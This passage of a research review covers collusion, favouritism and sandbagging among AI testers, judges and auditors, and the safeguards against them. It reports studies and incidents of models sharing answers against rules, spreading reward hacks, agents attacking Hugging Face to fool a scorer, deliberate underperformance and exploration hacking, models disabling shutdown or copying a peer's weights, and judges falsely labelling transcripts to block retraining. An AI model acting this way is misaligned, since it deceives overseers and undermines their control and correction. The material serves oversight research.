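| Relation between judge and writer | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

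The bias score was close to zero for both kinds of student when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers. Both pairs of teachers with high scores included Gemini, so the bias may depend on how different the two teachers' styles are.

The judges did not seem to favour their students knowingly. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, they did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers.

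Even a judge with no taste for a particular style can favour models that make its own mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine judges to mark the answers of 39 models right or wrong without a key. They measured similarity between models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.)

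Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. In a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Much of the apparent favouritism could therefore come from gaps in knowledge that the judge shares with the model it is grading.

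### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A tester from another company would solve much of the problem if shared mistakes came mainly from a shared developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone.

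With other factors held constant, two models from the same company agreed only 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often on the first and 5 points more often on the second. In a study of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made mistakes more like those of similarly capable models from other developers.

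Newer work mostly agrees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that on one benchmark the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The average correlation was 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight judge, whose weights anyone can download.

If these correlations also applied to missed bugs, 10.7% of the flaws in the worked example would get through with a tester from another leading company, and 5.1% with an equally good open-weight tester. With an open-weight tester that missed 40% of flaws instead of 20%, only 9.4% would get through. A weaker tester can therefore be the better choice if its mistakes are different enough, though nobody has shown that correlations between judges carry over to testing code.

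Other results point to a similar conclusion, with some qualifications:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed together on about 3% of questions. This was far more often than the correlations between pairs would predict, even with only one model per company.
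- Among small models estimating quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear sign that models from one family shared more errors than other pairs did.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This probably overstates the problem, because any two forecasters err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Two that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

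### Going easy on one's own work

A model can also be lenient towards its own work because of where that work appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes and replies to suspicious emails. Sometimes the action appeared in a user message in a new conversation. At other times it appeared as the model's own previous reply, or the model had to write and rate it in a single reply.

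Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. When they rated their own code in a new conversation, they scored a change that worked above one that didn't 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated code from their previous reply, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. In one test, the bias made models five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

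Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and much weaker when the researchers inserted another author's work as the model's reply. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work. Khullar and colleagues think this bias probably has a different cause from deliberate collusion, though its effect on oversight is similar.

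Self-attribution bias complicates one of the checks for collusion described earlier, in which the developer gives the tester another author's program with the same bug. A model that wrote and tested its own program in one conversation might miss the bug there but catch it in the other author's program, just as a colluding tester would. To tell bias from collusion, the developer can show the model its own program in a new conversation, as text from a user. The bias should then mostly disappear, but a model that has learned to pass its own programs should still do so if it recognises its own style.

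### How Petri audits a model

All of these effects could distort automated audits, such as those run with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, describe its three roles, which work together as follows:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation and the behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the user's messages, invents tools for the target and makes up the results when the target uses them.
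3. The target responds, and the auditor adapts its next move over many turns.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action that nobody requested.

The auditor has more influence than the author of a fixed test, because it decides throughout the conversation how hard to push.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) reports two experiments. In both, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were the auditors, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged every transcript.

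The first experiment covered 10 targets and aimed to reduce evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote the seeds to be more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor to redo. On Claude models, the median relative drop in evaluation awareness was 21.7% with the rewritten seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. The work targeted awareness that models state in their reasoning, and Anthropic has no concrete evidence yet of how much it affects unstated awareness.

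The second experiment used 181 seeds, including 70 new ones. Two auditors each ran every seed once on each target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. They come from the only two families that supplied both an auditor and a judge, and Claude Opus 4.5 was itself one of the judges. Their results could be due to favouritism or to better behaviour.

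Anthropic published averages over both auditors and all three judges, which can't distinguish between these explanations, but a breakdown by judge could. Suppose a Claude judge gave Claude targets an average of 0.10 for deception and GPT targets 0.20, while a GPT judge gave both 0.15. If both judges scored the same transcripts, the disagreement must come from the judges rather than the targets' behaviour.

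A breakdown by auditor would be harder to interpret because each auditor produces different transcripts. If a Claude auditor found less wrong with Claude targets than a GPT auditor did, the Claude auditor might share the targets' blind spots, or the targets might recognise tests more easily when Claude wrote them.

### Does it matter which model does the auditing?

Slater and colleagues had one model audit itself, though they did not set out to test favouritism. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets, and three judges from unrelated families. Each auditor audited each target 20 times, looking for reward hacking on impossible coding tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, Grok's audits of the two targets averaged 3.9 and 4.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averages were close to the minimum for both.

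Grok therefore found more reward hacking in itself than GPT-5.6 Sol found in Grok. Any leniency Grok showed towards itself had less effect than the difference between the two auditors. The instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers gave the auditors examples of the target's past behaviour and a summary of a related benchmark, reward hacking scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The summary alone produced most of the increase.

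*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the target, auditor and judge each influenced scores in its own auditing tool. Partial η², the share of the variation in scores that one factor explains once the other factors are accounted for, was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Much of the disagreement between judges was about how severely to score overall, which matters little when comparing two targets, but changing the auditor could change the comparison itself. The models in this analysis were all versions of Qwen3.5, so it can't show whether auditors favour their own family, but it suggests that breaking results down by auditor would be at least as valuable as breaking them down by judge.

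Some researchers use related models in every role. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge to compare several trained versions of GPT-4.1. Any leniency towards the GPT family would probably affect all the versions similarly, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

### How training data can pass on hidden traits

A model that writes training material can also make other models more like itself, even if the material seems to have nothing to do with the trait it passes on. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

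1. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, such as pandas.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher trains on 10,000 of the sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

For comparison, a second student trains on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. With a Qwen model, the panda teacher's student named pandas more often than the comparison student did. Some other animals, including elephants and dogs, became less popular instead. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral one.

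Filtering is unlikely to prevent this, because a classifier trained to tell the panda teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance. How the models are related matters more, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in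 only 12.9% without a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's training service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the LoRA explanation covers those results.

Subliminal learning matters for model-written curricula because the proposer and solver often start from the same weights. A validity gate can't detect it, since every task may be sound. But in most of the self-play systems described earlier, the solver learns from its own answers and doesn't imitate the proposer's text, so subliminal learning can't happen the way it did in these experiments. It could if the proposer also wrote worked solutions for the solver to copy.

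A judge can also pass its preferences to a student model through its scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write invented words or numbers and rewarded it with scores from a judge that preferred a particular animal. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. Of 48 combinations of model, animals and type of text, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and the student's actual choices often did not change. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also pass on these traits.

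Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family in their study. A reward from running code should not carry a judge's preferences. Curricula are therefore most exposed to this transfer when a model from the solver's own family grades the answers.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait passed from a teacher model to its first student, it faded only slowly as later students learned from earlier ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a developer who checks only for the teacher's known traits may miss it. If the model that wrote the curriculum also writes the tests, it may share these traits with the target, which would raise ρ in the worked example and let more flaws through.

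## Do current models coordinate or hold back on purpose?

A judge can favour its own model family without aiming to, but in some recent cases models have deliberately underperformed, shared answers against explicit rules or knowingly given another model a false grade. The implications of each case depend on where the behaviour came from. If researchers told a model to cheat, its success shows only that it can. If they trained it to cheat, the result shows that training can produce the behaviour, but not that ordinary training will. Cases where a model cheated spontaneously, without being told or trained to, are a better guide to what a developer should expect, though an experiment can make cheating so easy that "spontaneous" is an overstatement.

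The real incidents found so far all involve targets helping other targets. Two targets that share answers make a test less informative, but the generator that wrote the test plays no part. The evidence that a generator will deliberately protect a target comes from a few experiments.

### Copies that share answers against the rules

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) had up to 128 copies of one model take the same four-question quiz. Each question asked what share of workers in a US state had construction jobs. The researchers made up the answers, so no copy could know them from training. Each copy had two of the four answers in its private notes, and each answer appeared in the notes of half the copies.

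In every round, each copy could add a note to one page of a shared wiki, read one page and then answer. The wiki had no search function and no list of pages, so a copy could find another copy's note only by typing the exact title of the page it was on. The prompt forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's. It didn't mention that the other players were copies of the same model.

Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy that lacked an answer gave the correct one after reading it in another copy's note. They call this the collusion rate, but "forbidden sharing" is more precise because every copy was a target. The average rate across five open-weight models rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

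Larger groups share more because it becomes more likely that someone has posted the answer under the title a reader tries. Let π be the chance that one holder of the answer has done so. With h holders, the chance that at least one has is

1 − (1 − π)^h.

In pairs of Qwen3-8B copies, where one copy holds each answer, the rate was 21%. In groups of 16, where eight copies hold each answer, the rate would be 85% if π were 0.21 for every reader. The actual rate was 58%, because some readers try titles that few holders use, and extra holders hardly help them. Once Tan and colleagues allowed for these differences between readers, results from pairs typically predicted the rate in groups of up to 16 to within 2 percentage points.

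With 32 or more copies, four of the five models shared more than results from pairs predicted. One reason is that copies respond to what others have already written. When the researchers showed Gemma copies a page from a 64-copy game, the copies that later held an answer posted it 63% of the time instead of 20%.

The researchers also ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule against sharing. The table shows half of the models, in order of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and short reasoning.

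| Model | MMLU-Pro | Sharing with the rule | Sharing without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 61.6% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 73.2% | 61.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.8% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8% | 4.5% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.9% | 6.9% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 0.0% | 55.2% |

The rule reduced sharing in eight of the 14 models, made no clear difference in four and slightly increased it in two, perhaps because reading the ban gave them the idea. Without the rule, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 settled on one page title and shared more than half the time. With it they never shared, so the model was able to coordinate and obeyed the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely used the wiki in either condition, so its never sharing under the rule is little evidence of obedience. More capable models did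 not share more, and under the rule they shared somewhat less, but that trend depends on the four Claude models in the comparison.

Two different models chose the same title less often than two copies of one model. Two Gemma copies matched 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen3-8B copy matched only 5% of the time. This supports the theoretical claim that focal points work best between copies.

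The sharing was spontaneous in that the prompt forbade it, but each copy was asked every round whether it wanted to write on the wiki, so none had to come up with the idea of using it. Tan and colleagues add that they studied only one quiz on one kind of wiki, and that the large groups included only open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The rates also depend on technical details. Qwen3-32B shared 3% of the time on the researchers' own hardware and 9% on a commercial host.

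### Would a model accept an unfair alliance?

The wiki game involved no agreement between the copies. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models an explicit agreement. In one of their two games, four players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and only the next player can challenge a claim. The researchers offered one player either a secret message channel or a secret strategic hint, to share with a partner of its choice. They told the player that the tool was unfair to the others. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

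Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools, the channel and the hint, at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused when the offer mentioned the unfairness. When it didn't, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time.

Removing the explicit instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint from 100% to 14%, but all eight open-weight models accepted or refused as before. Accepting an offer also did not guarantee an alliance. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's hints took effect, because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused every invitation.

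The players were equals in a game, so this case is closer to collusion between two targets than between a generator and a target. The hint for the card game included an instruction that partners should not challenge each other, even when they suspected a bluff. Following it resembles lenient testing, because a player withholds a check to protect its partner. But the leniency came from the hint, and the models chose only whether to accept it.

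### Cheating that spreads through a team

Models can also pick up cheating from each other without any alliance. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each had a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

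Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was empty. Most of the increase came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

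Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The accepted cheat seems to have this effect both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing how to do it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat.

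Vaid tested how far cheating spreads by building networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planting one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating persisted more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

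Most of these figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Four other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns against treating this as a stable ranking, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents copied cheats spontaneously and against the rules. This copying isn't collusion, even between targets, because an agent gains nothing when a teammate copies its cheat. Testers that could see each other's accepted tests might spread soft tests similarly, but Vaid's agents only solved problems and didn't write any.

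### What OpenAI's agents shared in 2026

Agents have also pooled information outside planned experiments. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Sydney Von Arx et al., collusion.wiki, September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents had to look up facts online, usually to answer a series of five questions with tight time limits. OpenAI had apparently meant them to read web pages but not to write on them.

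In late May the agents posted lists of useful links. From mid-June they addressed each other directly, asked for answers, pooled their results and exchanged advice on getting around restrictions. Sharing answers helped because the agents had very little time for each question after the first. Von Arx and colleagues could see only the public posts, not the agents' private reasoning, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. This matters because in training, a correct answer copied from the wiki would have earned reward and so reinforced the copying.

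There is better evidence about the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents communicated during a hacking benchmark. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

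Some of the benchmark's tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. At first the agents mostly asked each other questions and requested help. Some that had the same task formed teams to solve it or cheat on it. Later, most messages shared ideas for cheating. The agents looked mainly for a general way to fool the automated scorer, because a method that worked for one impossible task would work for all of them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

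Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that its recruit had no score to lose. This fits the test-writing game, in which a small outside benefit is enough to motivate collusion when a model has little reward to lose.

In both incidents, targets helped other targets, and nobody had instructed the agents to share information. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible in July was an internal research prototype that the company did not plan to release. The July incident is therefore stronger evidence of what such systems can do than of how often public models would do it.

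### Wrong answers on purpose

Unlike sharing answers, which makes a target look better than it is, sandbagging makes it look worse. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers told leading models to underperform on selected tests, and other work in which some models underperformed as part of spontaneous scheming.

Sandbagging is hard to prove because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with patients who exaggerate their symptoms, and use multiple-choice questions to detect the exaggeration. A model that guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand attempts, so a model that scores 10 can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them.

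This method failed on small models that researchers had told to sandbag. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that none of the 12 combinations in a pilot study scored significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B followed the instruction by favouring certain positions, choosing option E or F 58% of the time. A model that picks positions regardless of content scores near chance, like a model that knows nothing.

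Researchers can also look for the intention in the model's reasoning. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a judge that reads the reasoning finds that the model gave it deliberately. The model was again instructed to sandbag, this time by a system prompt which said that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to the model being modified, and that it should therefore covertly underperform. This check would miss a model that kept its intention out of its written reasoning.

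Models can also sandbag without a direct order. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that underperformed in response to cues about what would happen after the evaluation, though they had not been trained to deceive. On programming tasks, however, the models wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag but then produced correct code. The paper's explanation is that code has to run, which leaves less room for subtle failure. If so, the result is less reassuring for models that write tests than for models that write other code, because a test can run correctly and still check only an easy case.

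Training can make sandbagging harder to detect. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. Detection based on accuracy alone failed because a sandbagging model can imitate a weaker one. Auditors do better when models don't conceal sabotage. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not learned to conceal it, and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless models.

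### Holding back on work that is hard to check

A tester could sandbag by writing poor tests, which are harder to measure than wrong answers. The closest experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), gave models 16 machine-learning projects, such as training a program to recognise whether a book review is positive. A hidden instruction told the model either to sabotage the project subtly or to imitate a weaker AI model. A second model then read the record of the work and rated how suspicious it looked from 1 to 10.

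Claude 3.5 Sonnet could sandbag without raising suspicion only after seeing an example of successful sandbagging, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do it without one. With an example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fell to the normal level of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and looked no more suspicious. Typical methods were choosing poor settings, using overly simple models, and training on too little data or for too short a time. Anthropic thought at the time that people would notice the sabotage, but both models are now far behind the best ones.

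The instructed models worked on ordinary projects, not on tests for other models. But Anthropic's discussion of how a deceptive model might behave also applies to test writing. The most effective saboteur would perform only as well as its predecessor on safety-related work that is hard to check, and normally on everything else, so it would never look worse than a model the developer already trusted. Anthropic gives proposing and improving metrics as an example of work with no clear measure of success. Writing an audit scenario is similar, since nobody knows in advance how many faults a good scenario should find.

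Anthropic also ran a preliminary experiment to test whether a dishonest assistant could persuade a judge to pick the worse of two solutions by praising the weaker one or underselling the stronger one. The dishonesty was again instructed, and the assistant acted alone.

### Avoiding what training would reinforce

A developer who suspects a tester of holding back might train it with a reward for every fault it finds. That works only if the tester sometimes finds one, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With eight attempts per group, a tester that finds a fault in 10% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 57% of groups. If it holds back enough to find one in only 0.1% of attempts, fewer than 1% of groups will contain a success.

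*Exploration hacking* is when a model deliberately limits what it tries in order to steer its own training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform using specific strategies, then tried to restore the lost abilities with reinforcement learning. The models resisted on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related tasks. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in, the result shows that exploration hacking can work, but not that models develop it on their own.

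Jang and colleagues also found that current leading models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training. The models did this more often when they picked up that information from their surroundings than when the researchers gave it to them directly. But sustaining resistance is much harder than reasoning about it. If a model trying to fail still succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts, about 80 of every 10,000 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and an algorithm like GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success in a group.

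Exploration hacking involves only the model in training and its developer. It could support collusion between a tester and a coder by keeping the tester lenient after the developer stops rewarding leniency, but the experiments did not include a second model.

### Deliberate leniency towards other models

Several studies from 2026 bear more directly on whether a model would protect another model from a test. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it examined acted to protect another model, in some conditions up to 99% of the time. They inserted deliberate errors, disabled shutdown procedures, pretended to comply and copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The prompts didn't tell them to do this and only described the model's past interactions with its peer. The Jerusalem Post, covering research on the same behaviour at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, adds that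 models could inflate a peer's scores when grading its work, which might keep it from being automatically removed.

The models were more protective of peers that had cooperated with them. That looks like the exchange of favours in repeated games, except that the protector had no promise of a return. The models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, which a strict exchange of favours wouldn't explain.

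A judge may also become lenient merely because a prompt mentions consequences. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three judges what would follow from their verdicts on the safety of a model's answers. The judges became more lenient in 58 of 72 comparisons. In the largest drop, DeepSeek-R1 called 23.3% of a set of bad answers unsafe, down from 33.1%. The prompt in that case said that the verdict would affect deployment, which the researchers had expected to make the judges stricter. A general tendency to avoid harsh verdicts when the stakes are high would explain both the overall leniency and this drop, even if the judges were not trying to protect the other model from retraining or decommissioning.

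*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) separated these explanations by changing which label would cause harm. Judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's request on ethical grounds. Some requests concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others concerned surveillance of citizens. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

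In the main version, the prompt said that the developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train the refusals away. Five Claude judges gave the false label, "compliant", in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four judges from other companies. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the developer would train against transcripts labelled *compliant*, the truthful label no longer threatened the refusals, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate of false labels fell from 74% to 3%. Both versions mentioned training, so general nervousness about the stakes can't explain the drop. Some judges also wrote in their reasoning that the truthful label would teach future models to obey harmful requests.

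Ambiguity in the definition explains part of the effect. Some judges argued that the refusing model had complied with its developer's wider guidelines, if not with the operator. A stricter definition that ruled out this argument reduced the Claude judges' rate of false labels to between 7% and 23%. In a separate run with the original definition, the judges had a formal option to decline to label a transcript. Most took it, but the judges still gave the false label in 4% to 27% of cases.

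Lynch and colleagues then ran the test on the generator by telling the auditor in Petri to add a label to its final report. When a truthful label would have led to retraining, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the false label in all ten of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten. GPT-5.4 gave it in none of its ten, though with so few runs its true rate could still be as high as 28%. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 runs produced a false label.

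This is the closest result here to collusion between a generator and a target, and the auditors were lenient without being told to be. But the leniency was in the label, not the test. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe, the auditor repeatedly pressed the target to run the experiment and accurately reported its refusals before mislabelling them. The researchers also chose the transcripts because Claude models tend to care about the issues involved, so the results can't show whether Claude was protecting another Claude model or a principle it cares about. Having Claude judge the same refusals from a GPT or Gemini model would have helped distinguish the two.

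The target refused for its own reasons and did nothing for the auditor. The auditor was lenient on its own initiative, to get an outcome it preferred. In the test-writing game, that preference would act like an outside benefit b that comes from the auditor's own values.

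## Which design choices reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Each failure described so far needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a large bonus for exposing faults discourages collusion but encourages a tester to invent faults. The table compares nine safeguards.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed rewards | Collusion | Shared blind spots, and tricks that fool the judge | Tester may invent faults |
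| Separate weights | Leniency that carries over from one role to the other | Pooled rewards, and blind spots from a common base model | A second model to train and run |
| Outside checks | Reward gaming, and wrong answers that both models accept | Valid tests that are too easy | A known solution, or code that can run |
| Many opponents | Reward gaming with a single trick | Attacks that the generator never tries | Many models to run |
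| Mixed model families | Shared blind spots and favouritism | Mistakes common to most models | The second model may be weaker |
| Random anonymous pairing | Collusion through returned favours | Leniency towards everyone | Tester loses useful background |
| Limits on communication | Explicit collusion | Tacit coordination | Tester sees less of the work |
| Human-written held-out tests | Weak model-written tests, whatever the cause | Cases that the authors overlook | Slow to write, and useless once leaked |
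| Planted flaws | Collusion and sandbagging by the tester | Kinds of flaw that nobody plants | Making, tracking and removing the flaws |

### Rewards, checks and channels

Opposed rewards are easy to add because the developer only has to change a formula, as with the rescaled coder's reward suggested for Code-A1. But they can't give a tester an ability it lacks, and in Google DeepMind's debate experiment they led the critic to quibble with correct solutions. Separate weights matter less than separate rewards, as the code-training systems showed. Training against many opponents, which OpenAI did to broaden its attacker's methods, improves the variety of a tester's tests more than its honesty.

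Outside checks, such as a validity gate that runs every generated task, do not depend on either model behaving well, but they can be faulty. *Veritas* (2026) used an AI agent to read the official checking programs of several benchmarks and write solutions designed to expose their mistakes. The researchers counted a mistake only after running such a solution against the real checker. In one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Across the benchmarks, checkers were more often too lenient than too strict.

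A developer can limit communication by deleting the comments from a program before the tester reads it. This would have blocked the coder's request for odd-length lists in the median example, and it has little downside. Hiding the whole program has a larger downside, because Code-A1's tester did better when it could see the code. Neither measure prevents tacit coordination.

Human-written tests help because people and models tend to make different mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which errors in model-written checks were tightly clustered, while human errors were widely spread. The model-written tests mostly covered mistakes that models make and missed many that people make. A small set of human-written tests can therefore catch errors that a large model-written set misses, provided neither the model writing the tests nor the model being tested has trained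 on it.

### Random, anonymous pairing

Two models that regularly test each other can trade favours, as in the repeated version of the test-writing game. Suppose the developer instead draws each model's partner at random from a pool of N others and assigns the roles at random. A generator that breaks a lenient deal gains 2 − b immediately. It then loses an average of b each time it meets the same partner again, which happens in one round out of N. The deal survives if

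b ≥ 2 / (1 + δ/(N(1 − δ))).

At δ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.02 for a fixed pair (0.01 if the roles strictly alternate), 0.18 for a pool of ten and about 1 for a pool of 100. Random pairing therefore does little to prevent collusion in a small pool if the models can recognise each other and give weight to future rewards.

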